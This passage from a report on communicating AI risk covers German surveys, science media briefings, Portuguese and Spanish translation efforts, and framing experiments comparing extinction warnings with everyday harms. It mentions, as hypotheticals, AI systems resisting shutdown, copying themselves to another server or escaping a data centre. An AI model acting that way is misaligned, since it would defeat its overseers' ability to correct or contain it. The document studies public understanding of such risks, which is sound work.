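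Across the 71 statements, perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences in overall value. Benefit had a greater weight (0.67) than risk (−0.49). How people felt about a development was not clearly related to how likely they thought it was. These are correlations between average ratings, so they can't show how Germans would respond to new information.

When participants had to choose the most important aim for AI governance, 45% picked human control and supervision, compared with 13% for transparency. A participant who wanted a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis would also have picked the first option, so campaigners could overstate the result if they presented it as public support for preventing a loss of control.

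Older people saw more risk in AI, and people who felt more prepared to use it saw somewhat less. Brauner and colleagues recommend courses and school lessons, partly to address perceived risks and low acceptance. Teaching people about AI is worthwhile, but this evidence doesn't show that it would reassure them. The link between readiness and perceived risk is weak, and people who like AI may be more inclined to learn about it. The researchers also asked people to rate their own readiness, which is the same weakness the bidt indicator has.

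*AI Perceptions Across Cultures* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), by the same researchers, compared 52 Germans with 60 Chinese participants. The Germans gave the statements a higher average risk score (+18 against +4). They also saw less benefit (+7 against +22) and gave a negative overall value (−12), whereas the Chinese participants gave a positive one (+20). The two groups didn't differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were.

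The researchers recruited these participants through their personal networks. Half of the Germans were 25 or younger, and most had a university degree. Their average risk score was 16 points lower than that of the 1,100 Germans in the survey, a slightly larger gap than the one between the German and Chinese participants in this study. Who takes part can evidently affect the scores as much as which country they live in. Only about 11 Germans rated each statement, so the scores for individual statements mean very little.

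### For and against neutral mediation

The SMC asks for no signatures and proposes no policy, so readers have less reason to suspect that someone has picked the facts to suit a demand. Its material also appears in newspapers and broadcasts, and participants in the Georgiadis study trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. The briefings let experts contradict each other, whereas the organisers of the Amsterdam debate left out a sceptic. A moderator can also press a speaker to be clear, as Hofmann did when she asked what losing a model meant.

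Whether any of this reaches the public depends on reporters and their editors. Neither transcript records how many journalists took part. Tracing the resulting coverage is laborious because a newspaper can quote Hoos without mentioning where he spoke, so someone would have to search for the speakers' names and distinctive phrases in the days after a briefing. The SMC could make this easier by asking participants to send in what they publish.

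Editors also write the headlines, and someone who reads only an alarming headline won't benefit from the careful interview below it. A study of European and American newspapers by Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo found that headlines about AI became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT, especially in regional papers.

The German surveys described here can't show whether briefings leave readers better informed, because none of them tested people on articles they had read. France, Germany and Spain also differ in too many other ways for us to credit calm reporting for the lower German figures in a September 2026 poll of the three countries (covered in a later section). Researchers could instead give some readers an article quoting only Hoos, others one quoting only Heesen and a third group one quoting both, then ask everyone what AI researchers disagree about.

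Guests invited by a neutral organiser may still have a stake in the subject. Kersting disclosed that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, only in the last minutes of the 2023 briefing, so journalists who had already left the call would have missed it. In 2026 he argued repeatedly that Germany talked too much about risks and should develop its own models, and said that he was helping to build one. He may be right, and he was open about his work, but the moderator would serve reporters better by announcing such interests at the start.

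False balance, where coverage gives two positions equal weight although the experts or the evidence mostly favour one, is harder to avoid. An article that set Hoos's comments on a ban against Heesen's comments on science fiction would suggest that researchers are split between two extremes. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, which fits neither extreme. Three or four guests can't represent a whole field, however carefully the SMC chooses them. Moderators could partly make up for this by asking each guest for a probability and an estimate of how many colleagues would agree.

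## Portuguese and Spanish: translating and adapting material

Horizonte IA ("AI Horizon") is a daily briefing on AI risk in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It summarises published material, much of it in English, whereas the German briefings let reporters question researchers in their own language. Its founder built it after attending ML4Good, a ten-day AI safety course that CeSIA created, and it was still in beta in 2026. The founder thought that almost none of the English discussion reached readers of other languages in an accessible, regular form.

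### How Horizonte IA works

Software monitors more than 50 sources in the three languages, including mainstream news outlets, specialist newsletters and research organisations. A language model, either Claude or ChatGPT, selects the most relevant stories, summarises them and translates the summaries. The briefing has six sections: transformative AI (systems powerful enough to change society profoundly), safety and risks, governance and policy, social impact, infrastructure and energy, and geopolitics and power.

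The Portuguese edition leads with the story that most affects Portugal, Brazil and the Portuguese-speaking countries of Africa, and the Spanish edition with the one that most affects the Spanish-speaking world. Only the English edition leads with the most important story globally. If an AI company reports a serious accident in California on the day a Brazilian state approves a data centre, readers of the Portuguese edition may see the data centre first.

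The same lead story also has to suit readers in very different countries. A deadline under the EU's AI Act changes the law for readers in Madrid, but it is foreign news in Mexico City. Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025) puts Mexico's share of the world's native Spanish speakers at about 25% and Spain's at 9%.

Horizonte IA's founder started from the software behind X-Risk Daily, a briefing that draws on about 30 English-language sources. X-Risk Daily uses Claude to rank stories by their importance for existential risk and explain why each one matters. Its creator admits that these explanations are "a bit hit and miss". Reusing the software saves a lot of work, and Horizonte IA's founder has offered to share details with anyone who wants to add another language. But unless each new user rewrites the instructions for choosing stories, every edition will use the same criteria for what is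 important.

Radar IA, a weekly companion at an even earlier stage, appears on Mondays in the same three languages. It is for readers without technical knowledge and explains each news story through an analogy from popular culture. The analogy only works if readers know the film or song and it resembles the news in the relevant way. *The Terminator* is widely known, but it suggests that AI becomes dangerous by deciding to make war on people. The sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water because he can't stop it, is closer to what researchers mean by loss of control. Spanish and Portuguese both use "sorcerer's apprentice" for someone who starts something they can't control.

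### Potential and actual readers

The founder's figure of roughly 900 million native speakers of Portuguese or Spanish is too high. The latest count by the Instituto Cervantes, the Spanish state's language institute, is more than 520 million native Spanish speakers, according to Diario Libre's *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales* (2026). For Portuguese, Pereira's *Saudação de abertura* (2026), a speech for World Portuguese Language Day, gives about 265 million. The total is about 785 million.

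Other counts are lower still. *List of languages by number of native speakers* reproduces 2026 figures from Ethnologue, a standard reference work on languages, which add up to 739 million native speakers. Even with non-native speakers included, the count is only 826 million in *The most spoken languages worldwide* (Wanyoike, 2026), which uses figures from the data company Statista.

The founder may have added the Portuguese figure to the Instituto Cervantes' 640 million "potential users" of Spanish, which gives 905 million. But the 640 million includes more than 24 million people who are still learning Spanish and 95 million with limited competence, such as emigrants' children who never fully learned it. Some of them would struggle with a briefing on AI policy. The mistake doesn't weaken the case for the project, since 739 million is about twice Ethnologue's figure for native speakers of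 English.

The number of people who read Horizonte IA or Radar IA is unknown. The founder has given no figures for visits or subscribers, and no evidence of what readers learned. X-Risk Daily had about 25 test readers after its first couple of months, so an audience in the dozens would be normal at this stage. An automated briefing costs almost nothing extra for each new reader, but those readers still have to find it. Publishing subscriber numbers by country would be an easy first step, and would show whether the Portuguese edition has any readers in Angola or Mozambique.

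### Safety, security and alignment

The term "AI safety" is itself hard to translate. In English, "safety" usually means preventing accidents and other unintended harm, while "security" means protection against attackers. French also has two words, but an English speaker is likely to match them wrongly. CeSIA explains that "safety" usually becomes "sécurité" and "security" becomes "sûreté". But in the nuclear industry, "sûreté" means preventing accidents, so a French campaigner who compares AI companies with nuclear power stations may have to use both words for the same idea.

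Spanish and Portuguese have a different problem, because "seguridad" and "segurança" can each mean either "safety" or "security". CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, uses "segurança" for "safety" in a paper on creating a national AI institute. Luís Borges Gouveia, who teaches in Portugal, uses the same word for "security" in slides on the risks of AI.

Suppose an English article reports that a company has dismissed half its safety team. A literal Brazilian Portuguese translation would be "a empresa demitiu metade da equipe de segurança", but many readers would take this to mean security guards or cybersecurity staff, rather than the people who check whether the company's AI might cause harm. The Portuguese for "the team that studies the dangers of its AI" is longer but clearer.

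In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and many observers took this as a sign that its priorities had changed. The natural translation of both names is the same in Spanish and in Portuguese, so the news is lost unless the translator adds a sentence explaining the change. A language model asked only to translate may not add one.

Aviation authorities writing in Spanish call safety "seguridad operacional", or "operational safety", to distinguish it from protection against hijackers. Writers on AI could add an adjective too, or they could name the danger directly by writing "preventing accidents with AI" or "preventing attacks on AI systems".

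"Alignment" translates directly as "alinhamento" in Portuguese and "alineamiento" or "alineación" in Spanish, but readers can't tell from these words what is supposed to align with what. "Alineación" is also the usual word for a football team's line-up. A writer should therefore explain the term at its first mention.

Translation can also make an explanation ambiguous. A Brazilian translation of an illustrated English web guide to AI safety defines the problem as making AI reliably serve "valores de humanidade". The original has "humane values", meaning kindness and decency rather than whatever humans want. "Humanidade" can mean either humaneness or humankind, and many readers will probably think of humankind first. The translator noticed the difficulty and kept a note explaining the difference, but a reader who skips it may think that researchers want AI to adopt every value people hold,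 including cruel ones.

### Literal translation and local adaptation

A literal translation is the easiest kind to check, because anyone who reads both languages can compare it with the original line by line. The Brazilian guide is mostly literal. It keeps "AI Safety" in brackets beside the Portuguese term, which helps readers search for more. The translator adapted the jokes and names more freely. The guide's cartoon robot is now called IAra, which combines "IA", the Portuguese abbreviation for AI, with the name of a water spirit from Brazilian folklore.

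The translation is also unfinished. The introduction explains the problems in Portuguese, then switches to English before it reaches the proposed solutions. The list of common misconceptions and the passage naming prominent researchers who reject fears about AI are in English too. Someone who reads only Portuguese learns about the dangers but not about the remedies or the disagreement among experts. If translators can't finish a text, they would do better to translate a short summary of the whole before translating the first half in detail.

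Translated material also goes out of date. The guide dates from 2024 and illustrates the limits of AI with image generators that couldn't reliably draw more than three objects. It also tells readers that current AI isn't a huge threat to safety, which looks doubtful after the incidents of summer 2026. If an English text is corrected, the Portuguese version stays wrong until a translator notices the change and updates it.

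Book publishers often adapt the title even when they translate the text closely. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of advanced AI, appeared in Brazil as *Inteligência artificial a nosso favor*, or "artificial intelligence in our favour". The Brazilian title is friendlier and may attract readers who would avoid a book that sounds like a warning, though it gives them less idea of what the book is about. Without sales figures, people outside the publishing house can't judge whether the change attracted more readers.

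Dubbing a video is cheap compared with making one, because the producers can reuse the animation. But Spanish and Portuguese usually need more syllables than English to say the same thing, so the translator has to cut words or make the narrator speak faster. Phrases such as "some researchers think" are easy to cut, but without them a disputed forecast sounds like a fact. There are no good figures for how many people have watched videos on AI risk dubbed into either language. A dubbed version on a separate channel has its own view count, but views of an extra audio track are included in the original video's total. Ego's video avoided these problems because he made it in French.

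Advice usually needs more adaptation than explanation does. An American article on voice-cloning fraud might refer victims to an American agency, but a Brazilian needs to know how to dispute a transfer made through Pix, the country's instant payment system. To adapt the advice, the translator has to find out how fraud works in Brazil, which takes some reporting. The result is more useful, but an editor can no longer check it against the English original.

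### Original work by local writers

*Sensible AI #20* covers responsible AI in both Spanish and English. Its writer, Karine, is an AI governance consultant who leads a professional group in Mexico. The issue includes new regulation in Latin America, which a translator of English news could easily miss. Karine invites readers to report errors and promises to fix them on the website. Readers can hold her responsible because she is named and answers her email, but an automated briefing lacks such a person unless its founder takes on that job.

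Her newsletter mostly advises companies, so it isn't public outreach in the sense used here. It recommends, for example, that they set up a committee on responsible AI and a channel for complaints about automated decisions. Its top story was also an English-language one, a ranking of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American charity. Most of the companies that build the most powerful systems are American, and local writers still have to report on them, but they can choose which questions to ask.

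Latin America has some people who could do this work. CeSIA says its 2024 course in Brazil helped start or revive groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil. Their members mainly want to bring more people into AI safety research, but they could also check translations, suggest local examples and point out what a project like Horizonte IA has missed. That would take a few hours a week, much less than running a newsroom.

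### Machine errors

Language models now write fluent Spanish and Portuguese, which makes their mistakes harder to notice. According to Diario Libre, Francisco Moreno Fernández, who directs the Instituto Cervantes' research centre on Spanish, said that machine translation depends on models based on English and that less common varieties of Spanish are poorly represented. The institute promotes Spanish, so its experts have a reason to stress the problem, and they gave no error rates. But differences between varieties are easy to find. In Portuguese, a Brazilian calls a computer user "usuário", whereas Gouveia writes "utilizador", as people in Portugal do, so a single Portuguese edition will sound slightly foreign to one group or the other.

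Errors of meaning matter more. One example is the headline of a 2026 article on Spanish and AI from the Cuban station Radio Caibarién, *El español ya suma diez millones de hablantes*. "Suma" can mean "adds" or "totals", so a translator who sees only the headline might write that Spanish has ten million speakers. In the article, ten million is the growth in a single year. A model given the whole article would probably get this right, but one given only the headline and opening lines, as in some news feeds, might not.

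Small error rates add up in a daily publication. If Horizonte IA published ten stories a day in three languages, and one summary in a hundred contained a serious mistake, it would publish about two serious mistakes a week. These numbers are only illustrative, since the founder has not published an error rate or described any human check. One bilingual volunteer could check the headline, figures and names in each lead story against the source before publication. Mistakes in selection are harder to catch because nobody sees the stories the model left out.

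### Whose priorities

Some Brazilians object to the agenda as well as the language. An article in Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, complains that the declaration governments adopted at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 deals almost entirely with extreme risks, such as loss of control, and neglects real and current ones. This is somewhat unfair, since the declaration also covered innovation and inclusion. But translating warnings about extinction into better Portuguese won't persuade readers who share the complaint.

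The Brazilian university FGV designed its one-day event in Rio de Janeiro, *AI Safety from the Global Majority*, to challenge "Western-centric assumptions" about AI safety. It planned workshops in which participants would identify the risks of particular technologies and discuss remedies suited to local conditions. CEBRI has also adapted a model from abroad, discussing an institute for AI safety and opportunities rather than for safety alone. People in a country that mostly buys AI from elsewhere may reasonably want to know what they could gain from it as well as what could go wrong.

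Local priorities shouldn't decide everything either. A model that escaped from an American data centre could harm people in Recife or Bogotá, even if no Brazilian or Colombian organisation had made that danger a priority. Horizonte IA's separate lead stories are a reasonable compromise, as long as a serious enough event can still displace the local news. Its founder could also ask readers in each country which stories they found useful and which they couldn't follow. Their answers would be a better guide to what needs adapting than a model's guess about what Brazilians or Mexicans care about.

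## Extinction or everyday harm: experiments on the message

Campaigners who worry about AI extinction risk disagree about whether to mention it first. Some do, while others start with jobs, children or fraud, because these are closer to people's lives, and hope to raise the larger danger later. Choosing which aspect of a subject to put first is called framing, and nearly all experiments on framing AI risk have used English speakers.

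### The case against starting with extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for starting with everyday harms. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they think most people react differently.

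They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and may respond by clinging to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic. Finally, they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience, such as an AI takeover, than with ones a parent can easily imagine, such as a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot.

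The other part of the argument is that, by November 2025, three years of prominent extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about a Californian teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

The psychological reasons come from research on other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has shown that they apply to AI communication. The search data are also weak evidence, because someone who has just read an article about extinction may have no reason to look it up, and counts of an English phrase miss most people who search in French or Polish. Polls from September 2026, covered in a later section, are better evidence of whether the claim about mobilisation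 still holds.

*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it affected public opinion even though it dealt with mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the main obstacle is unfamiliarity rather than fear of death, and that real incidents could therefore remove it.

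### Ranking 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call everything important.

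Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's summary says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

The test ranked six messages against each other, so one had to come last even if all of them would move people to act. It had no comparison group and did not measure participants' views before and after reading. Participants also had to predict their own behaviour, which people often do badly. The result is a good reason for an American petition to open with jobs instead of extinction, but it does not show that a message about extinction puts people off or that they learn nothing from it.

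The ranking also fits poorly with the idea that people avoid reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and focus groups discussing children kept returning to two teenagers' suicides. Lack of personal connection is a more convincing explanation for the low score of the existential risk messages.

With three messages per theme, a single bad one can greatly affect the theme's result. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the mental health theme's result. Without it, participants would have picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A different set of extinction messages might have done better too.

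People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the theme that did best, but rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Menon and Zhang's experiment on job warnings suggests something similar.

### Worries in France, Germany, Poland and Sweden

The paper also uses a larger survey that did include non-English-speaking countries. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, but didn't test messages. Across the five countries, 60% were worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while 31% said AI made them hopeful about humanity's future. AI ranked low on a list of social problems.

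These are averages across five countries, two of them English-speaking, so a Polish organiser can't tell from them what Poles worry about. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the survey, highlights one national difference. If a partner formed a deep emotional or romantic relationship with an AI, 50% of Americans would call it infidelity, compared with 37% of French respondents. A campaign about AI companions might therefore cause less outrage in France, though answers about adult partners are weak evidence of how parents feel.

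Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse") describes a similar survey of 2,013 Swedes, which the think tank ran with Seismic in March 2026. As in the other five countries, 57% worried about mass unemployment. But 72% worried about scam bots, and 72% about sexualised deepfake images of children. Only 29% of workers expected AI to automate much of their own job. A Swedish campaign that wanted to start with a personal risk might do better with fraud than with jobs.

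Swedes also seem open to the idea that people could lose control of AI. Three in five agreed that if people create AI smarter than themselves, they will inevitably lose control of it, and 44% wanted to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence. But respondents gave these answers when prompted about AI, and the first statement is worded strongly enough to invite agreement. When Futurion asked about social problems in general, AI ranked 15th out of 19.

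### The case for talking about extinction

People who read that AI may take their jobs don't learn why an AI system might resist being switched off, so an organisation that wants to inform them about loss of control can't rely only on messages about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues instead want to mobilise enough people to get AI regulated, and they hope the rules will also reduce the larger risks.

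They call this a spillover. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, and laws that make developers liable for harm, all of which could later help prevent a catastrophe. Their model is the environmental movement, which brought together separate concerns such as air quality and biodiversity. But they accept that a campaign about children might end with age limits on chatbots, which would not stop a model from copying itself to another server.

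Public understanding is even less likely than regulation to carry over from everyday harms to extinction risk. Voters who support audits because of what happened to a teenager may be satisfied with an audit that looks only for harm to teenagers. Someone has to tell them why a model might try to escape, and that a different kind of test is needed to find out whether it can.

The claim that people can't bear the subject also looks too strong. The share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction without being prompted has risen steeply since 2022. Of the news items the Existential Risk Observatory tested, Yudkowsky's bleak article raised participants' risk estimates the most. Neither result shows that people will join a movement, but people who instinctively shut out the subject probably wouldn't respond this way.

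If a group whose members mainly fear extinction talks only about jobs, it hides its reasons for campaigning, and people who discover this may also distrust what it said about jobs. The French pause campaigners avoid this problem by starting with employment and then explaining loss of control. *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that talk of an AI doomsday should stop because AI already does harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to such arguments by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

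### Fear, hope and belief in regulation

If organisers do talk about extinction, they have to decide how frightening to be. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment on this question with 1,200 Americans, which Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles. All three said that future AI could lead to catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The "fear" article covered only the risks, the "hope" article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the "mixed" article moved from fear to hope.

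Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised ratings of extinction risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% chose the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The fear article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. If the four groups were equal in size, the 7-point difference in the highest rating has a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points and represents about 21 people. The article clearly had an effect, but more than nine in ten of its readers still didn't consider the risk extremely high.

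Readers who felt more afraid rated the risk higher, but they found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect. Making a text more alarming may therefore help less than an organiser expects, especially with readers who already suspect exaggeration.

Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher in all three groups that read an article than in the control group. It was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles weren't statistically significant. People were more supportive if they thought regulation would work and if they found the article credible. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

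This suggests that a warning should include a credible account of what a government could do, which fits the general finding that frightening messages work better when they come with advice. But Johanna assigned which article people read, not whether they believed regulation works, and people who already favoured regulation may have been readier to say that it does. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to give two groups the same warning and give only one group evidence that regulation works.

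The fear and hope articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. That is evidence against the idea that fear simply makes people turn away, although Johanna didn't check whether they later did so. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistics. Otto Barten pointed out that, with only one article per emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

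### Whether extinction distracts from present harm

Critics of extinction warnings often say they distract from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from current harms. The first step is doubtful, because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry. The paper takes another version more seriously, in which technology executives warn about extinction while resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

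Hoes and Gilardi tested critics' claim that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's everyday harms. In February, May and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the extinction headlines and the others would differ only in content. If the critics were right, people who read about extinction would take bias, misinformation and job losses less seriously than the control group did.

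The table shows how much extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Question about immediate harms | Scale | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI of causing them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How serious would they be? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what the critics predict. The drop of 0.42 in May, about 5% of the scale, came close to significance. On its own, it might suggest that extinction headlines distract people a little, but it disappeared in the larger experiment a month later.

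Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Emma Hoes, who did not appear to want to help extinction campaigners, announced the result with a reference to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the reference obnoxious but welcomes the finding.

The experiments do not rule out distraction in the press and in parliaments. People can give two dangers high ratings at once, but front-page space and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A study of that would have to follow newspapers and parliaments over several years.

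The difference between ratings and forced choices also explains why this study and Seismic's message test can both be right. Hoes and Gilardi let people rate every risk as worrying, and worry about extinction didn't reduce worry about bias. Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages, and they preferred others to the one about extinction. In a University of Zurich news release, Fabrizio Gilardi said that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or". An organiser can cover both kinds of risk in half an hour but has to choose one for a single headline.

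### Describing AI as if it were a person

Critics object to saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", because such words may make AI seem more capable or threatening than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 US residents whose main language was English.

Most of them, 718 people, answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts described the systems in human terms, while the other half gave the same information without doing so. For example, "how they think and make the decisions they do" became "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test.

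The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including views on loss of control, responsibility for harm and whether AI would replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With both technologies combined, the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show how years of reading about machines that "want" things might affect people. But an organiser with only an afternoon to improve a translation should probably spend it on the facts rather than on replacing words like "decides".

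Results for English may not apply directly to other languages, because grammar limits the choice of pronoun. English writers call an AI system "it". In French, "une IA" is grammatically feminine, so even technical texts use "elle", which also means "she". The German "die KI" likewise takes "sie". French and German readers are used to objects having a gender, so the pronoun may have no effect, but nobody has tested this for AI.

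The other 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for safety testing was 37, meaning that the answers were 37 times as probable if views had changed as if they hadn't. For the effect on society, it was more than 147,000. Surprisingly, participants' views on whether people could lose control of AI did not clearly change.

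One possible explanation is that Hou and colleagues, to avoid repeating themselves, asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading. If people found the second set harder to agree with, the change in questions would have hidden a real increase in concern. The questions on safety testing also differed, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the wording. The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers. They could have checked for the problem by comparing the group with those that read neutral texts and answered the same questions.

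### Dividing the public by values

The results so far are mostly averages over a whole sample, and a message that works on average can fail with a particular audience. Audience segmentation is meant to address this by sorting people into groups and finding out which messages work for each. The simplest way is to sort by age or income, but people of the same age and income can still disagree about what matters in life.

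Climate Outreach, a British charity, sorts people by their core values. Its project Britain Talks Climate began with a survey of 10,385 people and uses seven groups, including Progressive Activists, Loyal Nationals and Disengaged Battlers. For each group, the charity works out which arguments about climate change persuade people and whom they trust to make them. It offers the results as a free toolkit and also provides training. Local councils can use its advice because the charity isn't tied to a party or campaign.

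On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben, a communications specialist with more than ten years' experience of climate work, proposed a version for AI. He suggests asking the same seven groups about AI, finding out whom each group trusts, and testing messages on them. He would then train clinicians, scientists and religious leaders to speak to people who aren't looking for information about AI. He thinks AI safety organisations have neglected this last step the most. He predicts that existing safety messages will do worse than messages about present harms in most of the groups, and expects opinions to change only modestly.

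A version for another country would need its own groups, because the British ones reflect British politics. A Belgian version would also have to work in both Dutch and French. Organisers in France and Germany could save money by starting from the groups that More in Common, a research organisation, has already published there. They would still need to ask people, in the local language, about AI and which messengers they trust, and to test messages within each group.

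Testing messages separately in each group is the expensive part. Testing three messages and a comparison text in seven groups, with about 400 people per text in each group, would require 11,200 people, slightly more than Climate Outreach's original survey. A small organisation could first test its messages on all the groups together and use the groups mainly to choose speakers.

Seismic's segmentation can't replace this work. Seismic asked respondents in all five countries to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and a computer sorted them into 20 groups based on their answers. Seismic picked out five groups that were likely to take civic action and were either worried about AI or exposed to it at work. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, use AI enthusiastically but fear for their white-collar jobs. Another, the World Guardians, are older, more affluent and more worried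 about society than about themselves.

With about 10,000 respondents and 20 groups, the average group has 500 people, or 100 per country, which is too few to tell whether French World Guardians think like American ones. Seismic chose these groups because they would be the easiest to mobilise. They already follow the news closely, so an organisation that wants to inform people who know little about AI should probably focus on other groups.

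### How far the English-language results carry over

People in continental Europe start from different opinions about AI than Americans and Britons do. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know what to think. These people might be easier to persuade, or they might not be interested.

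The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports on a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, including Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. Social divides over AI and job security followed similar patterns in all eight. British findings about which kinds of people worry most may therefore be a reasonable first guess for Spain, even if the overall level of worry differs.

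The finding that frightening material raises concern is among the more likely to hold in other countries. Such material raised at least some measure of concern in Johanna's study, in Hoes and Gilardi's, and in the group of 97 who read about catastrophe. Dutch or Spanish readers would probably react too, although the size of the effect could easily differ.

The ranking of themes is a much less reliable guide. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and living costs probably raised the score for jobs in the United States. They also cite a 2025 European survey in which more than 60% of respondents viewed AI and robots at work positively. Stronger employment protection may make a warning about jobs less alarming in Germany than in Ohio. But Swedes, who have strong unions, worry about mass unemployment as much as the five-country average.

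The result on belief in regulation may be the hardest to transfer to other countries. Johanna's question referred to an American agency and to rules that didn't yet exist. The European Union already has an AI Act, so a French reader may judge regulation by what that law has done. If the law seems weak, a hopeful article about regulation could lose credibility.

### An experiment in several languages

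Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same messages to randomly chosen groups in several countries. Arntz and her colleagues have already run an experiment on automation in both Germany and the United States, so the basic design is practical. France, Germany and Spain would be a good start, with Britain included to allow comparison with the earlier research.

In each country, one group would read an article about loss of control and extinction, a second would read one about jobs, and a third would read one that starts with jobs and goes on to loss of control. A fourth group would read about something unrelated to AI. Two writers should produce separate versions of each article, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good text. A second translator should translate each translated article back into English to reveal changes in meaning, such as a lost "may" or "some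 experts".

All participants would then answer the same questions about facts, expert disagreement, worry, distress and specific policies. The researchers could end the survey with links to a petition and further reading, and record who clicks. Four weeks later, they would ask the questions again in what looks like a separate survey, to make it harder for participants to guess the expected answers.

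With 800 people per group at the follow-up, the study would have 12,800 participants, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined. If 30% dropped out before the follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit about 18,300. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for an article's effect in one country, and 7 points for the difference between two countries. A smaller study could still show whether an article works, but not whether it works better in Spain than in Britain.

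If readers of the jobs article knew no more about loss of control after four weeks than people who had read nothing about AI, that would confirm that talking about everyday harms doesn't inform people about the larger danger, even if it leads them to sign petitions. If the combined article taught readers as much as the extinction article and led to as many signatures as the jobs article, organisers would have little reason to choose between the two subjects. They could use the combined article wherever it worked and look for a different opening where it didn't.

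## Public talks and citizens' panels

A public talk lasts about an hour and a citizens' panel lasts several days, which is long enough to explain how people could lose control of AI and why experts disagree about it. Participants can also ask about anything they haven't understood.

### An hour at Harvard

At the Harvard talk on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

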